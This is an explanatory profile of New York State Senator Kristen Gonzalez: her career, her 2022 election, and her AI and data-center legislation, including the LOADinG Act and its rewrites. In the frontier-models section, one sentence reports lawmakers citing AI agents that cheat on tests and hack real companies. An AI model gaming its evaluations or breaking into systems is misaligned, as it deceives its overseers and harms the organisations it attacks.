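# Kristen Gonzalez: from Queens organizer to New York State senator and author of AI laws

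## Who is Kristen Gonzalez, and how did she reach the State Senate?

Kristen Gonzalez (born 1995) is an American politician who has represented the 59th district in the New York State Senate since January 2023. The district covers parts of western Queens, northern Brooklyn and the East Side of Manhattan. She is a Democrat and a member of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), a membership organization that mostly runs its candidates in Democratic primaries. According to the New York State Senate's *About Kristen Gonzalez*, she is the youngest woman ever elected to the chamber and chairs two of its committees, Elections and Internet and Technology.

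People who follow AI policy know her mainly for her work on technology. As chair of the Internet and Technology Committee, she helps decide which technology bills reach the full Senate. She wrote the LOADinG Act, a law on state agencies' use of AI that the governor signed in December 2024, and she told PoliticsNY (2025) that her proudest bill of that year's session was a second version of the act. In August 2026 she announced a statewide tour to promote a bill on AI data centers, according to the New York State Senate's *Newsroom* (2026). But she first won her seat on a platform of housing, energy and health care.

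### Education and early jobs

Gonzalez grew up in Elmhurst, Queens. Her mother came from Puerto Rico, and her father, who was from Colombia, died when she was young. From sixth grade she attended a private school on Manhattan's Upper East Side on a scholarship. She told Greenpointers (2022), a Brooklyn neighborhood news site, that the commute made her political because she saw immigrant workers waiting for a free charity breakfast at her station in Queens and businessmen lining up for Starbucks where she got off.

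Gonzalez studied political science and race and ethnicity studies at Columbia University, as Kaye reported in *New Queens Senate district opens gate for progressive LIC candidate* when she entered the race. She also led the campus College Democrats. Her official biography lists work in the New York City Council, the Obama White House and the office of Senator Chuck Schumer. At the Council, she served on the Young Women's Advisory Council, which wrote policy recommendations. The two Washington posts were internships. Fischetti reports in *Gonzalez runs for new Senate district* that she dropped out of Columbia to take them, in what would have been her senior year.

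Gonzalez worked on Latino engagement in the White House Office of Public Engagement. She spent election night in 2016 at the White House, according to her answers to a questionnaire for the Jim Owles Liberal Democratic Club (*Candidate Answers to JOLDC*). After Donald Trump took office, she returned to New York and finished her degree. She told Kaye she had realized that some of the most consequential legislation was local and state.

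Kristen Gonzalez's official biography calls her a "former tech worker." She was a product manager at American Express, the payment card company. Product managers decide what a product should do and coordinate the people who build it, usually without writing code. When Gonzalez launched her campaign in February 2022, Kaye described Gonzalez's employer only as "a tech company." The New York Post named American Express three days later, and Citizens Union's *Voters Guide* (2022) lists the same employer and role. According to her campaign's *About Kristen*, she began working in technology after she returned from Washington and finished her degree, so in 2017 at the earliest. She still worked at American Express in mid-August 2022, a week before the primary. Neither her campaign biography nor her Senate biography says when she started there or which products she worked on. The job gave her experience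 of product work at a large company, but nothing on record connects it with AI.

### Organizing in Queens

Her unpaid work in the same years is more clearly linked to what she later did in Albany. In 2018 she joined Queens Community Board 4, one of the local bodies that advise the city on land use and services. Run for Something's *Kristen Gonzalez* (2022), an endorsement from a group that backs young candidates, credits her with leading the board's census committee. She was also founding secretary of the Western Queens Community Land Trust. Community land trusts own land on behalf of a neighborhood and keep it off the speculative market. She campaigned against a gas power plant in Astoria. During the pandemic she co-founded The Node Project, a mutual aid group that paid stipends so organizers and marginalized people could get the technology they needed.

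Gonzalez came to technology policy through DSA. She joined in 2018 and, as Fischetti reported, organized its Tech Action working group in New York City. The group rallied support for the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, a city bill to make the police disclose what surveillance technology they use. She then helped create Internet For All, a campaign with a 46-page blueprint for city-owned broadband. At the time, the state comptroller counted more than a million New Yorkers without quality service.

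Will Luckman, another member of the working group, argued against leaving broadband to private companies in testimony to the City Council (Luckman, 2020, *Statement of Will Luckman*). He objected that the city was handing public assets to private providers without price controls or meaningful oversight, and that the mayor's plan would have the public build new infrastructure for companies to run at a profit. Gonzalez made a similar complaint when Fischetti asked about Mayor Eric Adams's hope of turning New York into a cryptocurrency hub. She said the plan would benefit wealthy investors while other residents had no basic internet access.

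Very little of this reached her 2022 platform. Fischetti listed her top three priorities as single-payer health care, publicly owned renewable energy, and a housing plank that combined "good cause" eviction rules, which limit a landlord's power to remove tenants, with an end to subsidies for luxury development. Citizens Union, a good-government group, summarized her platform as housing, climate and health care. Kaye's longer list includes publicly owned utilities, which could include broadband. In the Jim Owles questionnaire, she mentioned technology only when describing her past organizing, though none of the club's roughly fifty questions asked about it. None of these accounts of her priorities mentions AI.

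### The 2022 race

In December 2021, while New York was redrawing its legislative districts, DSA approached Gonzalez about running if a new, vacant seat appeared. On February 1, 2022, the legislature published a map with such a seat, the 17th, and she declared her candidacy the next day. The proposed district ran from Long Island City and Greenpoint to Woodhaven and Ozone Park. Hispanic residents were its largest group, at about 38 percent, and she presented her candidacy as a chance for historic representation.

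A court found that map unconstitutional, and in May a special master, an outside expert working for the court, drew another. The new map eliminated the proposed 17th district and put Long Island City, where Gonzalez lived, into a new 59th district with most of Astoria and part of Manhattan (Murray, 2022, *Progressive Candidates Engage in War of Words*). The old 59th was between Buffalo and Rochester, so the new seat had no incumbent. Only about 17 percent of the new district's residents are Hispanic, which weakened her original argument, but the district included most of Astoria, where DSA was strong.

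The ruling also split New York's primaries between two dates. Voters chose nominees for governor and the State Assembly in June, and for the State Senate and the US House on August 23, according to Manatt's *August 2022 New York State Elections Update* (2022).

Her main opponent was Elizabeth Crowley, who had served on the City Council from 2009 to 2017. Crowley is a cousin of Joe Crowley, the congressman and Queens party leader whom Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had unseated in 2018, and many observers treated the race as a rerun of that contest. The county party, Mayor Adams and most of organized labor backed Crowley. Citizens Union also preferred her because of her experience. Gonzalez had the support of Ocasio-Cortez, the Working Families Party (a smaller party to the left of the Democrats) and local DSA officeholders, including Zohran Mamdani, then in the Assembly.

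Crowley also had far more money, although estimates of the gap vary. Purushothaman (2022), in *Socialist Kristen Gonzalez*, an interview in the socialist magazine Jacobin, put Crowley's spending at four times Gonzalez's. In July, City & State's *Elizabeth Crowley raises over $500,000 in campaign for state Senate* (2022) reported that she had raised more than three times as much as Gonzalez, including $168,000 from unions. A month later, Kaye, in *Konst drops out of Wester Queens Senate race*, reported that Crowley had raised more than $1.5 million and Gonzalez about $217,000, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Candidates' own accounts exclude spending by independent expenditure committees, which may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a campaign. THE CITY (2022) described a flood of such spending for Crowley in the final weeks, much of it from the real estate industry.

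Nomiki Konst, a political commentator, entered the race on June 1 as a second candidate on the left, and Gonzalez's supporters accused her of splitting the vote. The two campaigns spent July trading accusations online. On August 13, the first day of early voting, Konst withdrew and endorsed Gonzalez. She blamed the amount of real estate money in the race (Murray, 2022, *Nomiki Konst Drops Out of Race for Senate District 59*). Her name stayed on the ballot, and she received 375 votes.

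Gonzalez won easily on August 23. Some accounts give the date as August 24, the morning after, when 99 percent of scanners had reported. The most commonly quoted figures come from that unofficial count, which gave Gonzalez 13,115 votes (58.1 percent) and Crowley 7,333 (32.5 percent). Ballotpedia's *Kristen Gonzalez* gives the final tally as 13,770 to 7,813, a margin of 25 points. In the winter, while planning for the old district, Gonzalez had told the Jim Owles club that she would need 12,000 votes. Fewer than 24,000 people voted in a district of nearly 300,000, and turnout that low helps a campaign with many volunteers knocking on doors.

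### General elections and re-election

The primary decided the race, as it usually does in this part of the city. Gonzalez had no opponent on the ballot that November or in the 2024 and 2026 general elections. Her only challenger since taking office has been Gus Lambropoulos, in the 2024 Democratic primary.

| Date | Election | Gonzalez | Nearest opponent on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 23, 2022 | Democratic primary | 13,770 (57.8%) | Elizabeth Crowley, 7,813 (32.8%) |
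| November 8, 2022 | General | 69,050 (98.9%) | None |
| June 25, 2024 | Democratic primary | 14,870 (85.1%) | Gus Lambropoulos, 2,543 (14.6%) |
| November 5, 2024 | General | 100,073 (98.9%) | None |
| November 3, 2026 | General | 76,900 (98.7%) | None |

The general election totals combine votes from two ballot lines, because New York lets several parties nominate the same candidate and adds up the votes. In 2026, 17,206 of Gonzalez's votes came on the Working Families line. Her third two-year term begins on January 1, 2027.

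Kristen Gonzalez gained the support of organized labor between her first primary and her second. In 2022 the state AFL-CIO, New York's main union federation, and the United Federation of Teachers backed her opponent, Crowley. Both were on the list of endorsers her campaign published for 2024. The campaign's three "big plans" were still housing, energy and health care, with no plank on technology. But in 2025 she told PoliticsNY that she had worked with the AFL-CIO on the second version of the LOADinG Act, part of her AI legislation.

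### How a bill becomes law in Albany

New York's legislature meets in Albany, the state capital, and has two chambers, a Senate of 63 members and an Assembly of 150. A bill introduced in the Senate goes first to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair can hold public hearings and sets the agenda, and a bill that never gets onto the agenda normally goes no further. Passing a bill is much harder for a chair than blocking one, because a bill her committee approves may still have to pass through another committee, such as Finance, and the majority leader controls which bills reach the Senate floor.

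She has no such power in the Assembly. Both chambers must pass the same text, each by a majority of all its seats, so a senator needs an Assembly member to sponsor an identical bill. Many bills pass one chamber and stall in the other. Bills that have not passed both by the end of the two-year session die, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them under new numbers. In S7543-B, the number of the LOADinG Act, the S stands for Senate and the B marks the second amended version of the text.

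A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but rarely does. New York governors also often use a middle option called a chapter amendment, named for the numbered "chapter" that each signed bill becomes in that year's laws. The legislature usually finishes its regular session in June, and the governor's staff may spend the rest of the year negotiating changes with a bill's sponsors. Once they agree, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes a second bill early in the new year to amend it.

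Sponsors have little bargaining power because the alternative is often a veto. Both chambers vote on the amendment, but only after negotiators have settled its terms in private. The amended law can differ considerably from the bill that was reported in the news when it passed. The LOADinG Act went through this process after the governor signed it in December 2024, and the amendment followed in February 2025.

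## How did technology become a main subject of her work, and what does she say about AI?

The Senate's majority leader appointed Gonzalez chair of the Internet and Technology Committee in early 2023, soon after she took office. She had hardly mentioned technology in her campaign, but the post gave her a reason to legislate on it. Her first technology bills as chair dealt with cybersecurity and online accounts rather than AI.

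The most substantial was the Secure Our Data Act (S5007), meant to prepare state agencies for ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's files until it pays. Under the bill, as Parry (2023) reported for the local news site QueensPost, the state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) would write data protection standards, and agencies would regularly test their systems, keep an inventory of them and plan how to respond to an attack. Gonzalez's committee approved the bill in February 2023, and the full Senate passed it on May 31. In March, at her proposal, the Senate had also included $500,000 for cybersecurity in its "one-house" budget, the chamber's opening position in talks with the Assembly and the governor. Both measures still needed approval from the Assembly and the governor, and accounts of her later work do not report that either measure received it.

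Parry counted four Gonzalez bills that had passed the Senate by early June 2023. Three concerned access to online accounts, information on economic abuse for people in shelters, and class action lawsuits, and none of the four protected private health data. The best-known New York bill to do so was Senator Liz Krueger's, which Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed in December 2025, the month Bloomberg Government published *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025).

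### Deepfakes in elections

Gonzalez introduced the LOADinG Act at the end of the 2023 session, but the first AI rules she helped enact were about deepfakes (realistic images, recordings or videos that software has made or altered) in elections. Hochul proposed disclosure rules in January 2024, and New York passed its election rules that April as part of the state budget. Gonzalez had her own bill, the FAIR Act (S8631), which she counts among her achievements in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Statement and Response to House Republicans' Efforts* (2025).

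The rules cover any person or organization that distributes a political communication containing "materially deceptive media" and knows that it is deceptive. The media must look or sound real to a reasonable person, and must show something that did not happen or significantly alter something that did. The distributor must add a label stating that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated." In audio messages, the label must be spoken. Satire and parody are exempt, and news outlets have some protection. A candidate whose voice or likeness appears without the label can ask a court to stop the distribution and seek legal costs.

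The law on deepfakes in political communications lets a campaign run one if it carries the label, although City & State's *Loading Act's author on New York's AI agenda*, a March 2025 interview with Gonzalez, credits her with "banning" them. In her 2026 budget, Hochul proposed a full ban on deceptive political AI content and labels on all AI-generated content, but neither survived negotiations, according to Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor that year, used AI heavily in his campaign messages, and Route Fifty suggested he might already have broken existing rules. The remedy for candidates is a lawsuit, which may come too late to matter in the last days of a race.

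### Her case for regulating AI

In the March 2025 interview with City & State, Gonzalez explained why she had worked on elections first, then state government, and only then companies. She started with elections because of their importance to democracy. She said it would make no sense to regulate the private sector "if we aren't holding ourselves to a high standard ..."

She had already applied that standard to New York City. In October 2023, the city launched an AI chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions. Journalists later found that some of its answers would have led owners to break the law. In *Testimony by Kristen Gonzalez, New York State Senator, on MyCity Portal* (2024), she told the City Council that officials had gone ahead despite experts' warnings that such tools could not give reliable information where it mattered. She also sought to regulate companies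 without waiting for government to reform, introducing the New York AI Act, her main private-sector bill, in early 2025, before state agencies had published the disclosures the LOADinG Act required.

She wants the rules for companies to depend on what an AI system does. She calls a system high-risk if it weighs heavily in a decision affecting someone's rights, liberties or welfare. Her usual example is hiring, because a person's livelihood depends on it. She said she wanted to make sure people use the technology responsibly, and "not necessarily" to regulate the technology itself.

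Industry groups ask for something broadly similar. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, recommended a "risk-based approach" in *What New York Can Learn from California’s AI Safety Bill Failure* and noted that many businesses use AI in ways that never directly affect a consumer. The dispute is over which uses count as high-risk and what a company must do about them.

Much of what Gonzalez says about AI concerns work. She called the LOADinG Act "a worker justice piece of legislation" and contrasted its protections for state employees with the federal layoffs then under way. She and Mario Cilento, president of the state AFL-CIO, wrote an op-ed that listed biased algorithms, deepfakes and the possible automation of millions of jobs as reasons for guardrails (Gonzalez and Cilento, in *LOADinG Act will ensure the state uses AI responsibly*). She also wants more technology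 workers to unionize.

She does not oppose AI itself, and told City & State that she would like to see "the possibility of a four-day workweek" if people used the tools effectively. Workers who produce the same amount in less time could work fewer hours for the same pay, but employers could instead keep the savings or cut staff. She did not name a bill that would bring about a shorter week. The closest she came in the interview was her support for unions, which could bargain for shorter hours.

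### The fight over a federal ban

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House of Representatives added a provision to a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. It had exceptions, including one for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, but it threatened most of what Gonzalez had passed or proposed. On May 14 she issued a statement against it and published a joint letter with legislators from six other states and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and prominent critic of the AI industry. The next day she sent House Speaker Mike Johnson another letter, signed by 55 New York legislators, according to *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and 50+ New York State Legislators Sign Letter* (2025).

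In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025) objected to a ban on state AI rules mainly because Congress itself had done almost nothing to regulate AI, so the ban would have removed those rules without replacing them. They cited deepfake laws in twenty states and a Colorado law on the use of AI in important decisions about consumers and employees.

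They also challenged the argument for a single national standard that Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer had made in the online publication Lawfare. A company that sells the same software across the country may have to satisfy different definitions, audits and deadlines in every state. Frazier and Thierer warned that this "patchwork" could slow American companies as competition with China was intensifying, and they urged Congress to override the states.

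Gonzalez and her co-authors called this a false choice, because there was no coherent federal law to choose over the patchwork. They said they would welcome a strong federal law. They also argued that American and Chinese companies build similar models from similar data, so any lead would be small and brief. They added that China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does and had caught up anyway.

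The letter's point about the missing federal law is stronger than its other arguments. The co-authors criticized Frazier and Thierer for not estimating the cost of regulation, but gave no estimate of their own. They called the cost trivial for trillion-dollar companies, which doesn't address the cost to small businesses. They also thought the ban probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. But Congress often overrides state law when it regulates interstate commerce, and the co-authors expected years of lawsuits over the question.

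The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. Gonzalez took the result as encouragement, telling Pluribus News before the 2026 legislative sessions that states now had "a mandate" to regulate and could develop ideas for a future federal law. President Trump kept looking for ways to override state rules, and business groups have kept making the patchwork argument. On October 5, 2026, Gonzalez testified at a New York City Council hearing on a set of AI bills, and the US Chamber of Commerce later sent in written objections. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued for the Chamber that the bills' broad definitions could cover routine office software, and that adding city rules to state ones would confuse small businesses most. The bills were the Council's rather than Gonzalez's, but they raise the same question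 of how many governments should regulate one product.

### The January 2026 hearing and AI Week

Gonzalez has used her committee's hearings to build support for the New York AI Act. She held one on high-risk AI in New York City on January 15, 2026, after postponing it from October 2025. New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Holds Legislative Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists twenty witnesses. They included two unions, DC37 and the Communications Workers of America; trade groups such as Tech:NYC, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance; the real estate company Zillow; a hospital association; academics; and civil rights and privacy organizations.

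The main disagreement was about whether to act yet. Senator John Liu said the industry witnesses claimed to share the bill's objectives but feared it would stifle innovation. Gonzalez said, more harshly, that they wanted "a wait and see approach." Both senators support regulation, and companies that want a narrower bill might reasonably object to having their position called inaction. Liu also recalled an expert comparing regulation to brakes, which allowed cars to go much faster.

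Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College, said rules are needed because the guarantees that computer scientists make about AI are statistical. A system with 98 percent accuracy is still wrong 2 percent of the time, she said, and much of AI governance consists of having a way to deal with those cases. Even a small error rate affects many people when a company makes a great many decisions. Julia Stoyanovich of New York University thought that guardrails would not be enough. She also asked for rights over personal data and for education to help auditors, workers and the public understand the systems.

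In February 2026 the committee approved eleven bills, including a ban on certain chatbots for minors. Gonzalez hoped the New York AI Act would pass that session, but it did not.

Every May, shortly before the legislative session ends, Gonzalez also runs AI Week at the Capitol in Albany, a few days of briefings, rallies and press conferences. In 2025 she used it to present a package of AI bills while Congress was debating the federal ban. She hosted the third AI Week, in May 2026, with Assembly members Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages. Solages sponsors the New York AI Act in the Assembly.

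That year's guests included Maria Raine, whose teenage son Adam died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Gonzalez introduced her on the Senate floor and told the family's story to support a bill on chatbots for minors, which Hochul signed that October. Gonzalez also published a report on the January hearing that included criticism from industry, according to New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages Wrap* (2026). On another day of the program, about a hundred advocates rallied for a three-year halt to new data center permits.

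### Data centers

Data centers are buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, and the largest use as much electricity as a small city. On June 2, 2026, Gonzalez introduced the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642), which combined parts of several earlier bills, some of them hers. Both chambers passed it two days later, at the end of the session. Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the Assembly's Energy Committee, sponsored it there.

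The bill would stop the state from issuing new permits for a year to data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 16,000 homes. Meanwhile the Department of Environmental Conservation would study the energy, water and pollution effects of data centers across the state. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) also lists lasting requirements:

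- a public hearing in the local community before any future permit
- separate electricity and water rates for data centers above 20 megawatts
- investment by those centers in the communities around them
- energy efficiency goals for centers above 5 megawatts, and labor standards for building them, including prevailing wages and American-made iron and steel

The separate electricity rate may matter more than the pause. If a utility has to expand the grid for a few very large customers, it can spread the cost over everyone's bills. A separate rate class makes it easier for regulators to charge those customers for the expansion. Gonzalez's office counted 28 large data centers waiting to connect to New York's grid, with a combined demand of 9,682 megawatts.

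The bill fits awkwardly with her remark that she was not necessarily regulating the technology itself, because it applies to buildings of a certain size whatever their computers do. A data center that ran only medical research would face the same pause as one that ran chatbots. She justifies this bill differently, arguing that technology should not "drive up our energy bills or exhaust our natural resources," a position close to the energy platform she first ran on.

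Hochul imposed a moratorium by executive order in July, before the bill reached her. According to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026), it was the first statewide moratorium imposed by any governor, and her staff kept negotiating with the legislature over broader legislation. Gonzalez still wanted the bill signed, because a later governor can cancel an executive order but needs the legislature to repeal a statute.

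In August she began her "NY Fights AI Data Centers" tour with the environmental group Food & Water Watch. The tour highlighted twelve places with existing or proposed large data centers. On August 22 activists rallied outside Tesla's factory in Buffalo, where Elon Musk had expressed interest in building a supercomputer (Food & Water Watch's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Kicks Off NY Fights AI Data Centers Tour*). The next day she met residents in Batavia who were worried about a data center that STREAM had proposed for an industrial site in the nearby town of Alabama (Orleans Hub's *State legislator brings ‘NY Fights AI Data Centers’ tour to Batavia today* (2026)).

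Data center companies generally reply that their projects bring construction work and local tax revenue, and that a pause in one state sends both to another. The tour was a poor test of that claim because its purpose was to hear from communities already fighting the projects. The bill's study would test it better if it compared the jobs and taxes with the costs.

The bill was still waiting for Hochul's signature in mid-October, when Gonzalez published the op-ed *New York still needs more AI regulation* (2026). On November 6 she submitted a public comment on the state's plan for a "generic" environmental impact statement on data centers, which would study data center development in general instead of one project. The state was consulting on the study's scope, so comments could still change which effects it would examine.

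### The most advanced models

On September 9, 2026, Governor Hochul warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from the most powerful AI systems, a danger that Gonzalez has seldom raised, and called for serious government action (WLEA's *Hochul Issues A Statement, With A Warning About A.I* (2026)). On November 10 her office said the state would open a center to test frontier AI, the most capable models, and to train safety experts. She had announced the plan in January, with $30 million from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and other donors (Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026)).

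Three days later, on November 13, Gonzalez issued a statement whose title refers to Hochul's "Recent AI Safety Announcement." The timing suggests she meant the testing center. But her office filed the statement under "Online Safety," the heading it had used two weeks earlier for the law on chatbots and minors, so the statement is weak evidence of a position on frontier models.

Her earlier record contains only brief references to catastrophe. The joint letter of May 2025 listed "catastrophic risks" among voters' worries and objected that the federal ban would block laws holding AI companies liable for catastrophic damage. The package she presented that month included the RAISE Act, another senator's bill setting safety rules for developers of frontier models. In interviews and press releases, though, she usually talks about jobs, biased decisions, deepfakes, chatbots and electricity costs.

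Other legislators have gone further. On September 3, 2026, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, the New York sponsors of the RAISE Act, joined legislators from Illinois and California in issuing an appeal, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*. They cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies. Gonzalez was not among the five who signed it.

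## What did her law on state agencies' AI require, and what is left of it?

The legislature passed the LOADinG Act on June 6, 2024. Its main rules required people to oversee the software that state agencies use in decisions about the public, and required the agencies to test that software for bias. Hochul signed the act on December 21 after striking a deal to rewrite it. The rewrite, which she signed on February 14, 2025, repealed both rules ten months before they were to take effect. It left a public AI inventory, yearly lists of the software that agencies use in personnel decisions, and job protections for state workers that expire in 2028.

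### The act as passed

The bill text, New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), applied to state departments, boards, commissions and public authorities, but not to the legislature or the courts. It covered automated decision-making systems, defined as software that automates, supports or replaces a human decision. The word "support" extended the definition to programs that only advise an official. The definition also covered programs that follow fixed rules without AI. Calculators, spreadsheets and tools for ordering office supplies were exempt.

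The law required meaningful human review whenever an agency used such a system to deliver public benefits or in a way that materially affected someone's rights, safety or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's limits, be trained in its use, and have the authority to change its decisions. The rule also applied to contractors acting for an agency, and it barred agencies from buying a system that would run without such review.

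Before using a system, an agency had to complete an impact assessment, signed by someone responsible for the human review. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, algorithms and training data, and test for accuracy, privacy and security risks, foreseeable misuse, and bias by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. The agency had to repeat the assessment at least every two years and before any major change to the system.

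If an assessment found "discriminatory or biased outcomes," the agency had to stop using the system and any information it had produced. This was the strictest rule in the bill, but it set no threshold for how much bias was too much. Under another clause, agencies were to outline ways to reduce any differences between groups, which suggests they could fix a system instead of abandoning it.

Agencies had to send each assessment to the governor and the leaders of both chambers at least thirty days before the system went into use, and publish it online. They could redact material for safety, privacy or security if they explained how they had made that decision. They also had to send the legislature a one-time report on the systems they already had, including the vendors.

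The labor section prohibited agencies from using these systems to dismiss state employees or cut their hours. Agencies also could not give software the duties employees already had, or future duties that employees would ordinarily perform. The bill set no fines and created no new right to sue, so its effect would have depended heavily on agencies' willingness to comply and on whether anyone read the assessments.

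### What the rewrite changed

Gonzalez herself sponsored the chapter amendment, S822, a second bill that rewrote the first. The table compares the bill that passed in 2024 with the text of S822, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025).

| Subject | As passed in June 2024 (S7543-B) | As amended in February 2025 (S822) |
|---|---|---|
| Short title | LOADinG Act | Repealed |
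| Human review | Required for benefits and for decisions affecting rights, safety or welfare | Repealed |
| Impact assessments | Before use and every two years | Repealed |
| Biased systems | Agency must stop using them | Repealed |
| Disclosure | Published assessments; one-time report to the legislature on existing systems | Yearly AI inventory; yearly list of employment tools on each agency's website |
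| Employees' existing jobs and duties | Protected, with no end date | Protected until July 1, 2028 |
| Future duties | Protected | Not protected |
| Start of the main rules | December 21, 2025 | July 1, 2025 |

A note in New York State Technology Law's *Impact assessments* (2025) gives the original section the odd label "Effective and Repealed July 1, 2025." In New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez speaks before the passing of her government* (2025), which announced the Senate's vote on the amendment, Gonzalez's office described the bill as "previously known as the LOADinG Act," though most people still use the old name.

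Suppose the state Department of Labor wanted software to score unemployment claims for signs of fraud and recommend which ones to refuse. The 2024 text named unemployment benefits. The department would have needed a trained examiner to oversee the software's decisions, with the power to overrule them. Before launch, it would have had to test whether the software wrongly flagged people of one national origin more often than others, and publish the results, perhaps with its fraud-detection methods blacked out. If the test found bias, the department would have had to stop using the software. A claimant might still not have known that software had scored her claim, because the assessment only had to describe a way of notifying people "if any" existed.

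Under the rewritten law, the software is not an automated employment decision-making tool, because it is used to decide on benefits, not hiring, pay or promotion. If it uses machine learning, it belongs in the AI inventory. The definition in New York State Technology Law's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Inventory* (2025) expressly includes decisions on eligibility for government benefits. The department would describe the software's purpose and use to ITS, which could withhold details from the public on security grounds. If the software only applied fixed rules, such as flagging every claim above a certain amount, it would not have to be listed.

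The amended law does not require an examiner to check the refusals or anyone to test for bias. The claimant can still appeal, but she has to notice the mistake and contest it herself. The state's AI policy, which ITS issued in January 2024, gives her some protection. According to the summary in ECOS's *Catching the AI Wave* (2024), the policy does not permit systems that make final decisions automatically. But ITS can change the policy without a vote of the legislature.

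The department's claims examiners keep their protection until July 2028. But if the state created a new benefit, the department could have software do the screening from the start, because the amended law no longer covers future duties. The protections also use the inventory's definition of AI, which covers only systems that may "directly impact the public." An agency automating its internal bookkeeping could argue that the protections do not apply to its bookkeepers.

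The amendment did add a useful public inventory of systems, which is yearly and has no expiration date. The original bill had no central public list, and its report on existing systems would have gone to the legislature only once.

### The governor's reasons and the reaction

In her signing statement, quoted by Justin (2024) in *New law will require state agencies to monitor use of generative AI*, Hochul said changes were needed so that regulation of these systems "is done appropriately," including by clarifying the disclosures and protecting rights under union contracts. These reasons explain the new disclosure rules, but not the removal of human review or bias testing. Justin also reported that Hochul had been reluctant to regulate generative AI at state level and thought broad oversight was ultimately a federal responsibility, which may better explain those omissions.

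Unions welcomed the law. The Public Employees Federation (PEF, 2024) called it a "rational and thoughtful approach" to managing the state workforce and thanked both Hochul and Gonzalez. Cilento, the AFL-CIO president who had campaigned for the bill with Gonzalez, said he was encouraged. Most of the provisions that directly concerned union members had survived, though they now had an end date.

Some press coverage that December misled readers by describing duties that Hochul had already agreed to remove. ABC News' *New York state government to monitor its use of AI* reported that agencies would have to assess their software, and that a person would have to monitor automated decisions on unemployment benefits. Justin likewise described published assessments every two years. Both accounts matched the text Hochul had signed. Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under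 Hochul Changes* (2024) reported the deal on December 26, including the removal of testing for harm to civil liberties. After the amendment passed, *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, in the privacy and technology law newsletter Byte Back, reported that human review and impact assessments were gone.

When City & State asked Gonzalez in March 2025 what the act did and did not do, she said she was "really proud" of the "chapter version." She described its inventory and employment disclosures and called its protections for state workers the first of their kind in the nation, but did not mention the rules it had lost. In July 2026, after the inventory had turned out to be incomplete, she blamed Hochul for watering down the transparency provisions, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use*.

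The two accounts are compatible because the labor section largely survived and most of the oversight did not. But someone who heard only the March account would not have known how much had been removed. New York Focus cited the state's power to redact the public inventory as an example of the weakening she complained about, but her original bill also let agencies redact their assessments. It would have required them to publish an explanation, which the amended law does not require of ITS.

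The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *New York's LOADinG Act* that even the surviving law prevents "almost any productivity improvements" from AI because unions can invoke it to delay new systems. That overstates the law's limits, since an agency may use AI to help the same staff process more claims, as long as it does not cut their jobs or hours. The criticism applies better to the ban on transferring existing duties to AI, because most useful software takes over some task that an employee used to do. The law does not define a "duty," so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a program that drafts routine letters.

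### A second bill and a second rewrite

Gonzalez introduced S7599 in April 2025, two months after the amendment, and both chambers passed its final version, S7599-C, in June. In the bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025), she restored impact assessments, their publication and the duty to stop using biased systems, and extended these rules beyond state agencies to counties, cities, towns, school districts, police and fire districts, and the public universities. ITS would have kept another inventory, covering software that automates, supports or replaces human decisions, whether or not it uses AI.

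S7599-C restored only part of the original act. It defined meaningful human review and referred to tools operating under such review, but no clause required it. The bill also left out the original protection for future duties. NYSUT (2025), the state teachers' union, wrote in a memo supporting the bill that the February amendment had required continued human review, but the amendment had repealed that requirement.

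Gonzalez told PoliticsNY in November 2025 that this was the bill she was proudest of that year. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025). The section on impact assessments was to take effect a year later.

On January 8, 2026, exactly a year after introducing the first chapter amendment, Gonzalez introduced a second one, S8831. Its text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), repeals the impact assessments, the duty to stop using biased systems and the extra inventory. The bill went from the Senate to the Assembly on January 21, and Hochul signed it on February 13 as chapter 86 of the laws of 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026).

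Job protections for employees of local governments, school districts and public universities survived, also until July 1, 2028. Those bodies must also publish yearly lists of their automated employment decision-making tools, but only "to the extent feasible," a condition the law does not apply to state agencies. CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a flyer from a union representing many local government workers, described the law simply as one against displacement, which was the main part of the bill for the union's members.

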